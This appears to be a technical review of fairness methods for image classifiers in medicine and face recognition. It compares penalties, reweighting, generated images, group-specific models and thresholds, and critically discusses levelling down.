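Two of the alternatives, balanced ERM and a separate model for each group, are simple. Four others, adversarial training, MeanMatch, MMDMatch and FairALM, aim at equalized odds. The remaining three, GroupDRO, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) and Just Train Twice (JTT), aim to help whoever the classifier serves worst. Unlike GroupDRO, ARL and JTT don't use recorded groups. ARL trains a second network to put more weight on images where the classifier's loss is high. JTT trains one classifier in the standard way, then trains another with extra weight on the images the first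 got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues kept a sixth of each collection as a test set and divided the rest into five folds. For every setting of every method, they trained five classifiers, using a different fold for validation each time and the other four for training. They then picked the setting with the best average worst-group AUC on the validation folds. To calculate 95% confidence intervals, they used the bootstrap, randomly resampling both the test images and the five trained classifiers 250 times and recalculating the result each time.

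No method significantly outperformed balanced ERM on any measure. JTT and ARL tended to produce worse, less well-calibrated classifiers. Balanced ERM beat standard training and the separate models in some cases, mainly on AUC. The comparison covers only one type of network, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. Still, a developer who can't show an improvement over balanced ERM has little reason to use a more complicated method.

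The equalized-odds methods barely narrowed the gaps in this comparison, because choosing settings by worst-group AUC favoured very weak penalties. To see what stronger penalties do, Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty weight to as much as 100 for the adversary, MeanMatch and MMDMatch, and plotted each racial group's results for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR.

At large weights, the gaps in recall and specificity shrank to zero, but AUC fell and calibration error rose in every racial group. The only improvement in any group was that recall sometimes rose, while specificity fell by a corresponding amount. The paper describes the drops in AUC as large but plots them without stating their size.

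This is likely because training can satisfy a strong penalty by making all patients' scores similar, so the classifier ranks them badly in every group.

The damage to calibration is partly unavoidable, because an imperfect score can't satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when base rates differ between groups. In MIMIC-CXR, "No finding" applies to 34.6% of White patients' images and 44.3% of Black patients' images. If a guideline recommends treatment above a 10% risk, and a score of 0.10 now means a 5% risk in one group and 15% in another, doctors who follow the guideline will overtreat the first group and undertreat the second.

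Group tables also don't show why a gap exists. All the methods had much lower AUC for older patients. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to read 1,200 reports that the labelling software had marked "no finding", and the radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of these labels. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40, with no significant difference between sexes or racial groups. Some of the apparent age gap may therefore come from wrong labels. Part of the gap may also be real but hard to remove, because older people often have several illnesses, which makes their X-rays harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't automatically try to correct every gap.

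### Face attributes

Zietlow and colleagues found a similar pattern with seven published fairness methods on CelebA. The task was to predict 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses, smiling and grey hair, whose labels are about equally reliable for men and women. The methods work in different ways:

- Oversampling shows the network some kinds of image more often.
- Domain-discriminative training predicts the attribute and the person's sex together.
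- Domain-independent training gives men and women separate output layers on top of shared features.
- The adversarial method tries to remove information about sex from the features.
- GAN debiasing adds artificial faces to the training set.
- The regularised method penalises the squared difference between men's and women's average scores among people who have the attribute.
- FairMixup penalises changes in the scores as blended images move from one sex to the other.

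The table compares each method with standard training on the same code or network, so the starting values differ. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over the 13 attributes. The better-served sex can differ between attributes.

| Method | Accuracy, better-served sex | Accuracy, worse-served sex | Lower true positive rate | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | 93.7 → 93.4 | 89.5 → 89.1 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
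| Domain-discriminative | 93.7 → 93.7 | 89.5 → 89.4 | 57.1 → 55.1 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Domain-independent | 93.7 → 93.0 | 89.5 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversarial | 93.7 → 93.2 | 89.5 → 88.1 | 57.1 → 40.7 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| GAN debiasing | 94.5 → 94.0 | 90.1 → 89.9 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Regularised | 94.5 → 94.4 | 90.1 → 87.9 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup | 93.9 → 90.4 | 91.4 → 86.4 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

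Six of the seven methods narrowed the gap in true positive rate, but all seven lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex. With the regularised method, the network detected the attributes less often in both sexes. The higher true positive rate fell from 73.9% to 56.1% and the lower one from 61.3% to 52.3%. Almost all of the lost accuracy was in the worse-served sex. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, from 92.5% to 91.1%, while the gap in true positive rate shrank by 70%. A reader who saw only these two measures, which are the ones usually reported, would probably think the method was a good trade-off.

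Zietlow and colleagues say that the best-served group loses the most performance. That is mostly true of true positive rates, but their accuracy figures often show the opposite. In five of the seven comparisons, the worse-served sex lost more accuracy, so the accuracy gap widened. With the regularised method, the gap grew from 4.3 to 6.6 points. A paper could therefore report better or worse parity for the same classifier, depending on the measure.

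Two methods fit the description of levelling down less well. Oversampling raised the lower true positive rate by 2.7 points and reduced the higher one by 4.9, which is how people usually imagine a fairness trade-off. Domain-independent training raised both rates, the lower by 9 points and the higher by 3.3, but lowered accuracy for each sex by about 0.6 points, a loss many doctors would accept if the attribute were a disease.

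Zietlow and colleagues prefer to judge methods by worst-group accuracy because a classifier can reach a perfect true positive rate by labelling everyone positive. This is a fair objection, but when few people have an attribute, a classifier can miss many of them and still be accurate. To decide whether domain-independent training is an improvement, a reader would also need to know whether standard training with a lower threshold could have produced the same rates.

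For every entry in the table, Zietlow and colleagues chose the point in training with the highest worst-group accuracy, using the same held-out images on which they report results. This makes standard training and the fairness methods all look a little better than they would on new photos. It also makes very small differences, such as the 0.1-point loss for domain-discriminative training, weak evidence, though the larger losses are more convincing.

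### Groups outside the constraint

A table of results for men and women can still hide harm that the method has done to smaller groups within each sex. A constraint on sex controls only the average error for men and for women, so errors could move from younger to older women without changing either average. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to favour one party.

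In Cherepanova and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, the equal-loss penalty had its biggest effect on consolidation, where it cut the AUC gap between the sexes on the test images from 0.088 to 0.016. Most of this reduction came from a fall in men's AUC from 0.896 to 0.835, while women's rose only from 0.808 to 0.819. The differences in AUC between neighbouring age groups also grew.

The experiment shows why a developer should check other attributes, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the age gap widened. Dividing the 234 test images by age makes the estimates even noisier. Cherepanova and colleagues also picked consolidation because the sex gap had narrowed most there, and they plot the age results without confidence intervals.

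The evidence from face recognition is stronger. Cherepanova and colleagues tested two of their networks on BUPT-Balancedface, a collection of photos labelled by race. They had trained one with a larger margin for women and the other with randomly flipped labels for men. The table gives accuracy in percent and uses the collection's names for the groups.

| Training | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
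|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3 | 90.2 | 94.1 | 94.7 |
| Larger margin for women | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Men's labels flipped | 93.8 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 94.4 |

The larger margin lowered accuracy for all four groups, including by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 points for Indian faces. Asian faces already had the lowest accuracy and Indian faces the highest, so the gap between them grew from 4.5 to 6.5 points. Cherepanova and colleagues found the difference between the two drops highly significant.

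Relative to their starting levels, error rates rose by nearly half for Asian faces (from 9.8% to 14.4%) and Indian faces (from 5.3% to 7.9%), and by about two thirds for African and Caucasian faces. Which group suffered most therefore depends on whether one measures the absolute or the relative increase in errors. The intervention harmed every racial group, and comparing only men and women would not have shown how the harm varied by race.

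Label flipping reduced the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 4.5 to 3.3 points, mainly because accuracy for Asian faces rose by 1.5 points. Cherepanova and colleagues write that label flipping improved accuracy for all four races, but by their own figures accuracy for Indian faces fell by 0.3 points.

They also labelled CelebA's validation photos by skin tone, since the larger margin had appeared to help women there, and looked at the photos on which the two networks disagreed. Dark-skinned people appeared in 6.3% of the photos that only the standard network got right, but in 3.8% of those that only the new network got right. The new network's mistakes therefore fell disproportionately on dark-skinned people, even though the gap between men and women had narrowed on the validation photos.

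Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, three racial groups and four age bands make 24 combinations, so a test set of 234 images has fewer than 10 per combination on average. A developer can at least check each recorded attribute separately, then check the combinations that contain enough people.

### A penalty across several attributes

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training penalty that covers age, race and sex together. In each training batch, the computer finds the group whose ill members have the lowest average score, which could be women, Black patients or people over 60. The penalty grows when ill people in that group score below healthy people from any group. A second penalty uses the group whose healthy members have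 the highest average score, and grows when those healthy people score above ill people from any group.

Each penalty focuses on the patients who are hardest to separate, using a smooth approximation to the lowest or highest score, and drops to zero once the separation is large enough. Making a better-served group's scores worse gives no direct benefit, which is an advantage over the equal-loss penalty.

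Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 maps of the retina, from which the classifier had to detect glaucoma, and on 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They measured disparity as

1 − ½ (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR).

This disparity is zero when all groups have the same rates. It uses ratios, so it isn't comparable with the gaps in other studies. If every group has the same true positive rate, false positive rates of 1% and 2% give a disparity of 0.25. True positive rates of 40% and 80% with equal false positive rates also give 0.25, although that difference is far more serious for patients.

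The table gives the disparity for each attribute, averaged over six training runs. Standard training had an AUC of 0.845 on the retinal maps and 0.749 on the X-rays.

| Images and method | Age | Race | Sex | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, standard training | 0.402 | 0.398 | 0.261 | – |
| Retina, GroupDRO | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.271 | −0.011 |
| Retina, new penalty | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
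| X-rays, standard training | 0.335 | 0.316 | 0.112 | – |
| X-rays, GroupDRO | 0.201 | 0.226 | 0.062 | −0.008 |
| X-rays, adversary | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.044 | −0.010 |
| X-rays, new penalty | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.054 | −0.007 |

Averaged over the three attributes, disparity fell from 0.354 to 0.226 on the retinal maps and from 0.254 to 0.127 on the X-rays. It fell for each attribute, so smaller gaps by sex or race didn't come with a wider gap by age. AUC fell far less than Zhang and colleagues describe for strong penalties. These results are good evidence that a penalty can bring error rates much closer together without a large drop in overall performance.

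The results from Kurian and colleagues don't rule out levelling down, because they include no true or false positive rates for individual groups. A small group could lose a lot of accuracy with little effect on overall AUC, and the gap in error rates can shrink because the better-served groups get worse. The comparison includes FairBatch, which adjusts the make-up of each batch during training, but not plain balanced ERM, which no method beat in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The X-ray set contains only patients with at least one of three conditions: fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a partly collapsed lung. A patient who is negative for one condition therefore always has another, so the false positive rates don't apply to healthy people.

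### Changes before the classifier sees the image

Gaps between groups can also change when a hospital changes how it produces images, even if the classifier stays the same. Some scanners use AI to reconstruct a clean image from a low-dose X-ray or a fast MRI scan. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) added realistic noise to CheXpert images, cleaned them with three kinds of reconstruction model, and gave the results to a classifier trained on the original images.

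Mean AUC over 12 findings changed by only about 1%, but the gaps between groups changed more. Wohlrapp and colleagues measured the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rate. Across their X-ray and MRI tasks, reconstruction increased this difference between the sexes by a median of 24%. The absolute change was usually small because the starting gap averaged only 5 percentage points, though some gaps changed by about 5 points.

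Testing 12 findings with three reconstruction models gave 36 comparisons per attribute on CheXpert. The sex gap widened significantly in eight comparisons and narrowed significantly in none, whereas chance alone would produce about two significant results. The age gap widened significantly in four comparisons and narrowed in eight. No change in the race gap was significant, but those estimates were very uncertain.

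Wohlrapp and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by retraining the reconstruction models while leaving the classifier unchanged. In one approach, they sampled small groups more often, and in the other, they added an equalized-odds penalty based on the classifier's output. They report limited success with both. The study therefore offers little evidence that developers can easily remove a gap at the reconstruction stage. It also shows that overall AUC can stay stable while results for individual groups change.

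### The case against levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues use cancer screening to explain when a fairness method goes wrong. Suppose a classifier misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can change the result from "low risk" to "high risk" for the Black patients about whom the classifier is least certain. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. The developer can continue until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the developer can close it only by changing some white patients' results from "high risk" to "low risk". Some of the patients whose results are lowered will have cancer, and no Black patient benefits from the change.

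Many methods raise one group's level and lower the other's because both groups have patients near the threshold, where answers are least certain and changing them reduces accuracy the least. Raising one group all the way to the other's level would also require changing answers that are more certain.

The most direct objection to the second change is that a missed cancer harms the patient, however many cancers the classifier misses in other groups. Philosophers call the general version of this the levelling-down objection. Strict egalitarians value equality for its own sake, so they have to say that making some people worse off and nobody better off is an improvement in at least one respect if it reduces inequality. Few philosophers think equality is the only thing that matters. Theories on which the worst-off take priority, or on which everyone should have enough, give no reason to make white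 patients' results worse.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also argue that taking a benefit away from everyone can insult the people who asked to share it. In one of their examples, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The comparison with classifiers is loose, since the city acted on purpose and most developers who level down don't notice they are doing it. A more practical worry is that a gap of zero makes the problem look solved, which reduces the pressure to collect better data or improve access to care.

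Mittelstadt and colleagues reject one defence of strict parity, that nobody deserves a higher chance of a wrong prediction than anyone else. That principle is a good reason to object to the original gap, but it doesn't show how extra errors in one group help the other.

#### When the groups compete

The argument for parity is much stronger when groups compete for something scarce. One patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another's, but a hospital may have only 100 appointments for follow-up scans. If all of them are taken, it can give 10 more to Group B only by taking them from Group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an advantage can be right in such cases. Their example is a college that can't afford to fund women's sports as generously as its most prestigious men's teams, and so has to cut the men's budget. They wouldn't call the transfer of scans levelling down,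 because they use the term only for losses that don't benefit the other group.

Equal true positive rates may still not be the right way to share the appointments. Suppose the classifier gives a 30% chance of cancer to each of the 10 patients who lose a scan and a 20% chance to each of the 10 who gain one. If these scores are correct, the hospital finds on average three fewer cancers in Group A and two more in Group B, a net loss of one. If the classifier underestimates risk in Group B, perhaps because its training labels missed some of that group's cancers, moving the scans might increase the total number found. The penalties used in training don't account for how many appointments exist or why the scores differ, so someone has to settle these questions separately.

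Mittelstadt and colleagues allow one more exception, for temporary protest. To support same-sex couples, Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether its marriage law was valid. A developer could similarly withhold good performance from a company's main customers until the classifier worked acceptably for everyone else. That decision would be deliberate and public, unlike a loss of accuracy that nobody notices because the paper reports only the gap between groups.

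In face recognition, evaluators first need to decide which kind of error counts as a loss. When police search a crowd for wanted people, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. When a government uses face checks to monitor visa holders, a missed match can make someone who is obeying the rules appear to be breaking them. A group with a lower match rate may therefore be better off in a police search but worse off under visa monitoring.

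Where parity does seem justified, developers can leave it until last. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can equalize a classifier with the best possible worst-group performance by making its results worse for the other groups. It is much harder to start with a classifier that is equally poor for everyone and make it work well for the worst-off group.

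## Closing the gap by improving results for the worse-served group

To avoid levelling down, a developer can leave the gap out of the training objective and try to improve the worse-served group's results directly. This may require more varied training images, a separate model for each group or extra information about the patient. The gap may stay the same or widen even when that group's results improve, so it can't be the only test of success.

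### When a wider gap is acceptable

Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, proposed a test that compares a new classifier with an existing one, group by group. In its strictest form, the new classifier passes if overall performance doesn't fall and

min over groups g of [performance(new, g) − performance(old, g)] ≥ 0.

Suppose the old classifier has an AUC of 0.80 for Group A and 0.76 for Group B. A new classifier with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.78 doubles the gap from 0.04 to 0.08, but it passes because both groups gain. A classifier with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.76 narrows the gap to 0.01, but it fails because Group A loses 0.03 and Group B gains nothing.

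Belhadj and colleagues tried the test on MIMIC-CXR, with five racial groups and 3,403 test images. They compared a standard chest X-ray classifier with one that also receives the patient's recorded race, one that also learns to predict race, and one trained with an adversary-like method to discard information about race. For lung lesions, adding race as an input widened the AUC gap but raised AUC in every group. Discarding race information narrowed the gap, but at least one group's AUC fell. The classifier that also predicted race showed no consistent pattern. The paper plots these changes but does not give their size in numbers.

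The result for race as an input is hard to interpret because race enters the network just before the final layer. That layer adds up its inputs, so race shifts the scores of all patients of one race by the same amount. This shift can raise pooled AUC but can't change the AUC within a group, so any gain there must come from differences in how the network learned to process the images, or from chance.

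The classifier that failed may also have done so by chance. If two classifiers were equally good and chance decided each group's result independently, all five groups would hold steady or improve only about once in 32 comparisons. A loss in one group out of five is therefore weak evidence of harm unless it is large. Belhadj and colleagues also excluded any group with fewer than five positive or five negative cases, so results could worsen for the smallest groups without affecting the verdict.

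Belhadj and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also favour large groups, because improving their results raises overall performance the most. A series of new classifiers could each pass without ever improving results for the worst-served group. The outcome also depends on the baseline, since almost any competent method will pass when compared with a badly trained classifier.

### Generating more varied faces

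More varied training images should reduce variance, which Zietlow and colleagues blame for most of the gap in deep classifiers. Their method, g-SMOTE, creates such images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a realistic face. They chose a type of GAN that also works in reverse and finds the code for a real photo. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, the method works as follows:

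1. Find the latent code of every training photo.
2. Pick a photo and find the photos with the most similar codes among those with the same label, such as other people wearing glasses.
3. Choose a few of these neighbours at random. The codes form the corners of a shape, such as a triangle or a pyramid.
4. Pick a random point inside the shape.
5. Turn that point into a new face and give it the same label.

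An older method, SMOTE, picks points only on the line between two examples, which gives less variety. Both methods assume that everything between the examples shares their label. If a point between two faces with glasses produces a face without them, the new image has the wrong label.

After each training step, the adaptive version measures each group's accuracy on held-out images, generates new images for the group with the lowest accuracy, and adds them to an extended training set. It then draws the next batch from either the original set or the extended one, choosing between them with a fixed probability so that artificial faces don't dominate training.

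Zietlow and colleagues tested both versions on CelebA and averaged the results over 32 attributes. They used either two groups, men and women, or four, dividing each sex into people with and without the attribute. In the table, "uniform" means g-SMOTE without the adaptive step, and the gap is the difference in true positive rate between the sexes.

| Setting and method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rate |
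|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 photos: standard | 89.41% | 85.68% | 23.18 points |
| Uniform | 89.58% | 85.91% | 24.65 |
| Adaptive | 89.57% | 85.93% | 25.00 |
| Four groups, 10,000 photos: standard | 85.65% | 62.16% | 19.41 |
| Uniform | 85.16% | 63.54% | 19.12 |
| Adaptive | 84.91% | 64.36% | 13.25 |
| Four groups, 160,000 photos: standard | 87.37% | 61.74% | 21.99 |
| Uniform | 87.27% | 61.84% | 21.91 |
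| Adaptive | 85.77% | 68.06% | 12.27 |

With two groups, overall and worst-group accuracy both rose slightly, so there was no trade-off between them. Targeting the worse-served sex made almost no difference. The worse-served sex gained only 0.25 points in accuracy, but the gain was fairly consistent, with increases on 28 of the 32 attributes and decreases on two. However, the gap in true positive rate grew by almost two points, so the result would count as a failure if judged only by equal opportunity.

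In a separate comparison over 13 attributes, adaptive g-SMOTE raised accuracy for the worse-served sex from 90.14% to 90.36%, but the lower of the two sexes' true positive rates fell from 61.3% to 59.8%. If the attribute were a disease, the classifier would make fewer mistakes overall but miss more of the people who had it, which could be a bad trade-off. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) tests generated images on tissue slides, X-rays and skin photos. In dermatology, it checks for this problem by measuring the true positive rate for high-risk conditions.

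The four-group results with 160,000 photos show a real trade-off, with worst-group accuracy rising by 6.3 points and overall accuracy falling by 1.6. More varied images probably don't explain the gain, because the uniform version barely changed the results. Among people who have an attribute, accuracy equals the true positive rate. If the attribute is rare and the classifier often misses it, predicting the attribute more often will raise worst-group accuracy and lower overall accuracy. Adding images of the weakest group encourages the classifier to do this. Lowering the threshold of the standard classifier might have had much of the same effect, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

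The uniform version helped more when photos were scarce. It raised worst-group accuracy by 1.4 points with 10,000 photos and by 0.1 with 160,000, as one would expect if it works by reducing variance.

Like the study's results for other fairness methods, these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the study also used the held-out images to choose which version of each model to report. The adaptive version also appears to use those images to find the weakest group.

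Simpler methods can also produce most of the improvement. Standard data augmentation makes random changes to the training images, such as rotating or cropping them. In a test over the 13 attributes, RandAugment, a common set of such changes, raised worst-group accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%. Using g-SMOTE alone raised it to 89.63%, and using both raised it to 90.33%. Developers should therefore compare any new method with a baseline that already uses good augmentation.

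Where collecting real images is possible, Zietlow and colleagues recommend a repeated cycle of testing on held-out images, collecting more data from the worst-served group and retraining.

### A separate model for each group

A developer can also train a separate model for each group and use it only for that group. If the new model for Group B is better than the existing one, Group B gets the new model while Group A keeps the old one and loses nothing. Xu, Duan and colleagues make this argument for skin disease in *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* (2026), accepting that avoiding a trade-off between groups requires extra computing.

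Choosing training images is difficult because a small group may have too few of its own, while images of other groups may show the disease differently. Xu and colleagues examined this problem with Fitzpatrick-17k, which has 16,577 photos of 114 skin conditions. They grouped skin types 1 to 3 as light and 4 to 6 as dark, trained classifiers on different ranges of skin type, and tested each classifier on both groups.

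For light skin, training on skin types 1 to 4 gave 2.1% better accuracy than training on all the images. For dark skin, training only on dark skin was worse than training only on light skin, probably because there were far more photos of light skin. A group's own images are not always the best training data for it, even when a model will serve nobody else. The size of the benefit for light skin is uncertain, because Xu and colleagues chose the best of several combinations after seeing the test results.

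The pattern also contradicts the common assumption that the smaller group in this dataset is worse served. Patients with light skin were the larger group, but a single model used for everyone was less accurate for them. A developer who relied on that assumption would have tried to improve results for the wrong patients.

Their method, SPARE, gives each training image a weight that depends on how useful it is for the target group. It uses two networks, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts the group. For each network, it estimates the smallest change to the image that would change the answer. If these distances are d(disease) and d(group), the weight is

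e^(−[α·d(disease) + (1 − α)·d(group)]),

where α sets the balance between them. Images near the border between two diagnoses get more weight because they help to locate that border. Images that resemble the target group also get more weight, and d(group) is zero if the network already assigns the image to that group. With α = 0.5, distances of 0.2 and 0.4 give a weight of 0.74, while distances of 1 and 2 give 0.22.

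On Fitzpatrick-17k, Xu and colleagues report that SPARE improved on earlier fairness methods by 4.0% for light skin and 3.7% for dark skin. The gap between the groups also shrank, though SPARE doesn't try to reduce it.

Unlike a single model, separate models require someone to know the patient's group before choosing which one to use. Hospitals usually record age and sex, but they may not record skin type, and a wrong entry sends the patient to the wrong model. Age also has no natural boundary, so if one model covers people up to 60 and another covers everyone older, a patient's result could change just because they turned 61. Each additional group, including each combination of attributes, requires another model to train, test and monitor.

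*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* trains features and classifiers for each group, then selects among them under the rule that no group's results may get worse. The study covers eye disease, skin cancer, X-rays and two sets of face images. Developers can check this rule only on the images they have when they make the selection, so a group's results may still get slightly worse on new patients.

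### Combining the specialists in one model

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of others, the teachers. Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Distillation*, use it to combine group specialists into a single model that doesn't need to know the patient's group. Their method, FairDi, has three stages:

1. Train a network on everyone, with more weight on difficult images and on groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern.
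2. Freeze every layer except the last. For each group, train a new last layer on that group's images only. These are the teachers.
3. Train another last layer, the student, on everyone. For each image, its objective is

   0.95 × τ² × D + 0.05 × weighted classification loss.

D measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of the teacher for that patient's group, and τ is a setting that softens the teacher's probabilities, here set to 1.5. The student learns mainly from the female specialist on images of women and from the male specialist on images of men. The developer needs group labels only for training. Each new last layer has only about 500 parameters, which limits how far the specialists can differ.

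Masroor and colleagues tested FairDi on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. On average, it improved both overall performance and group parity compared with standard training. Average AUC rose from 0.849 to 0.914, average worst-group AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.905, and the average gap between groups fell from 0.059 to 0.017.

The averages are misleading, however, because about 70% of the rise in overall AUC comes from Papila, a collection of just 420 photos on which standard training did very badly. With patients grouped by age, AUC on Papila rose from 0.650 to 0.981. But only 15 of the photos show glaucoma in someone aged 60 or under, and the test set is a fifth of the collection, so the AUC for younger patients depends on about three photos with the disease.

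The baseline is also uncertain. On HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin photos, with patients grouped by sex, standard training has an AUC of 0.852 in the main comparison but 0.889 in a later experiment on what appears to be the same task. FairDi's AUC of 0.956 is an improvement of either 0.104 or 0.067, depending on which baseline is used. About three quarters of the average improvement was present after the first stage, before any specialists existed. That stage also uses CutMix, which augments the training data by pasting patches of one image into another. On Papila, adding CutMix alone to standard training raised AUC from 0.843 to 0.914, though it widened the gap between the sexes to 0.150.

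The chest X-ray results are more reliable because the test sets contain tens of thousands of images. Across the six X-ray comparisons, overall AUC rose by only 0.006 on average and worst-group AUC by 0.023. For age on CheXpert, FairDi raised the worse-served group's AUC from 0.784 to 0.850 but lowered the other group's from 0.887 to 0.878. FairDi was meant to avoid this trade-off, although the gain was much larger than the loss. On MIMIC-CXR, both age groups gained. Both racial groups also gained there, but the better-served one gained more, so the gap nearly doubled from 0.009 to 0.016. The result for race therefore satisfies positive-sum fairness but not a criterion based on the gap.

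### Letting the image choose the model

In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) keep the specialists separate but don't require the patient's group at the time of diagnosis. In their system, PecMan, a gating network selects which specialists to use and whether to involve a clinician, based on the image. Another network combines the answers. The developer sets the minimum share of cases the AI handles.

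About half of the skin-photo cases from HAM10000 went to the specialists, and the gating network sent about 30% of those to the specialist for the other sex. These mismatches did little harm because each specialist also worked reasonably well for the other sex. Matching patients to the right specialist may therefore matter less than having several models whose answers can be combined.

The study compares methods by the area under a curve that plots AUC against the share of cases the AI handles alone. On HAM10000, this area was 97.6% for PecMan, 95.9% for FairDi and 91.3% for standard training. On MIMIC-CXR, with patients grouped by race, the figures were 93.0%, 91.4% and 90.5%. These aren't ordinary AUCs, and much of PecMan's lead may come from combining people with AI. The fairness methods it is compared with have only two points on the curve, one where the AI decides every case and one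 where the clinician does.

The researchers also simulated the clinicians by flipping a few of the correct labels at random, which made them 95% accurate on chest X-rays and 98% accurate on HAM10000. Real doctors tend to make mistakes on difficult images, where the AI is likely to be wrong too. A second opinion corrects random mistakes much more easily, so PecMan would probably gain less in a hospital. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues describe the simulation as a simplified benchmark and note that maintenance becomes more complicated as the number of groups grows.

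### How the results compare

The next table shows the change from standard training, except for SPARE, which is compared with earlier fairness methods. The table omits PecMan because its main results aren't ordinary AUCs. "Internal" means the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

| Method | Data and groups | Overall | Worst-served group | Gap | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
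| Adaptive g-SMOTE, 10,000 photos | CelebA, sex | Accuracy 89.4% → 89.6% | 85.7% → 85.9% | TPR: 23.2 → 25.0 points | Internal, also used for choices |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE, 160,000 photos | CelebA, sex and attribute | Accuracy 87.4% → 85.8% | 61.7% → 68.1% | TPR: 22.0 → 12.3 points | Internal, also used for choices |
| FairDi | HAM10000, sex | AUC 0.852 → 0.956 | 0.831 → 0.955 | 0.033 → below 0.001 | Internal |
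| FairDi | CheXpert, age | AUC 0.881 → 0.874 | 0.784 → 0.850 | 0.103 → 0.028 | Internal |
| FairDi | MIMIC-CXR, age | AUC 0.864 → 0.879 | 0.811 → 0.856 | 0.053 → 0.038 | Internal |
| FairDi | MIMIC-CXR, race | AUC 0.863 → 0.881 | 0.855 → 0.871 | 0.009 → 0.016 | Internal |
| Race as an input | MIMIC-CXR, race, lung lesions | AUC rose | AUC rose | Widened | Internal |
| SPARE | Fitzpatrick-17k, skin type | No AUC reported | Light skin +4.0%, dark skin +3.7% | Narrowed | Internal |

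Results for the worst-served group improved in every row, unlike with most of the parity methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested on faces. Overall performance fell in two rows, by 1.6 percentage points of accuracy in one and 0.007 AUC in the other. In both, the worst-served group's gain was several times the overall loss.

The largest gains without any loss were on small collections, where standard training had the most room for improvement. On the large X-ray collections, overall AUC rose by at most about 0.02. A developer with few images can therefore reasonably hope to improve results for every group. One with hundreds of thousands can expect smaller gains and should check whether any group does worse as a result.

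## Setting match thresholds and correcting scores in face verification

The owner of a face verification system can change how errors are distributed across groups without retraining the network, either by moving the match threshold or by correcting the similarity scores before comparing them with the threshold.

### One threshold for two groups

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs showing two different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. The true match rate is 1 − FNMR. Operators usually want a very low FMR, such as 1 in 1,000 or less, so a few pairs of unusually similar strangers determine the result.

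In an invented example, scores for pairs of photos showing different people are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 in Group A and 0.15 in Group B. Scores for pairs showing the same person are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0.60 in both groups. All four distributions have a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Threshold | False matches per 100,000 pairs of strangers, A / B | Missed matches, A / B |
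|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for both | 135 / 621 | 2.3% / 2.3% |
| 0.45 for both | 23 / 135 | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B | 135 / 135 | 2.3% / 6.7% |

With a shared threshold of 0.40, strangers in Group B are 4.6 times as likely to match as strangers in Group A. Raising the threshold to 0.45 cuts false matches in both groups but nearly triples missed matches. The difference between the groups' false match rates falls from 486 to 112 per 100,000, while their ratio rises from 4.6 to 5.8, so whether the gap shrinks or grows depends on the measure.

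Separate thresholds equalise the false match rates, but Group B then has three times as many missed matches. The network separates Group B's matching and non-matching pairs less well, and no threshold can change that. Separate thresholds also require information about each person's group. A passport gate could read a traveller's sex from the document, but not their skin type.

### How separate thresholds can hide a gap

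Now suppose that same-person pairs in Group B also score 0.05 higher, averaging 0.65. If each group gets the threshold that maximises its own accuracy (0.35 for A and 0.40 for B), both groups reach 99.4% on a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so a paper that reported only accuracy would show no gap. A deployed system with one threshold of 0.40 would still produce 135 false matches per 100,000 in Group A and 621 in Group B.

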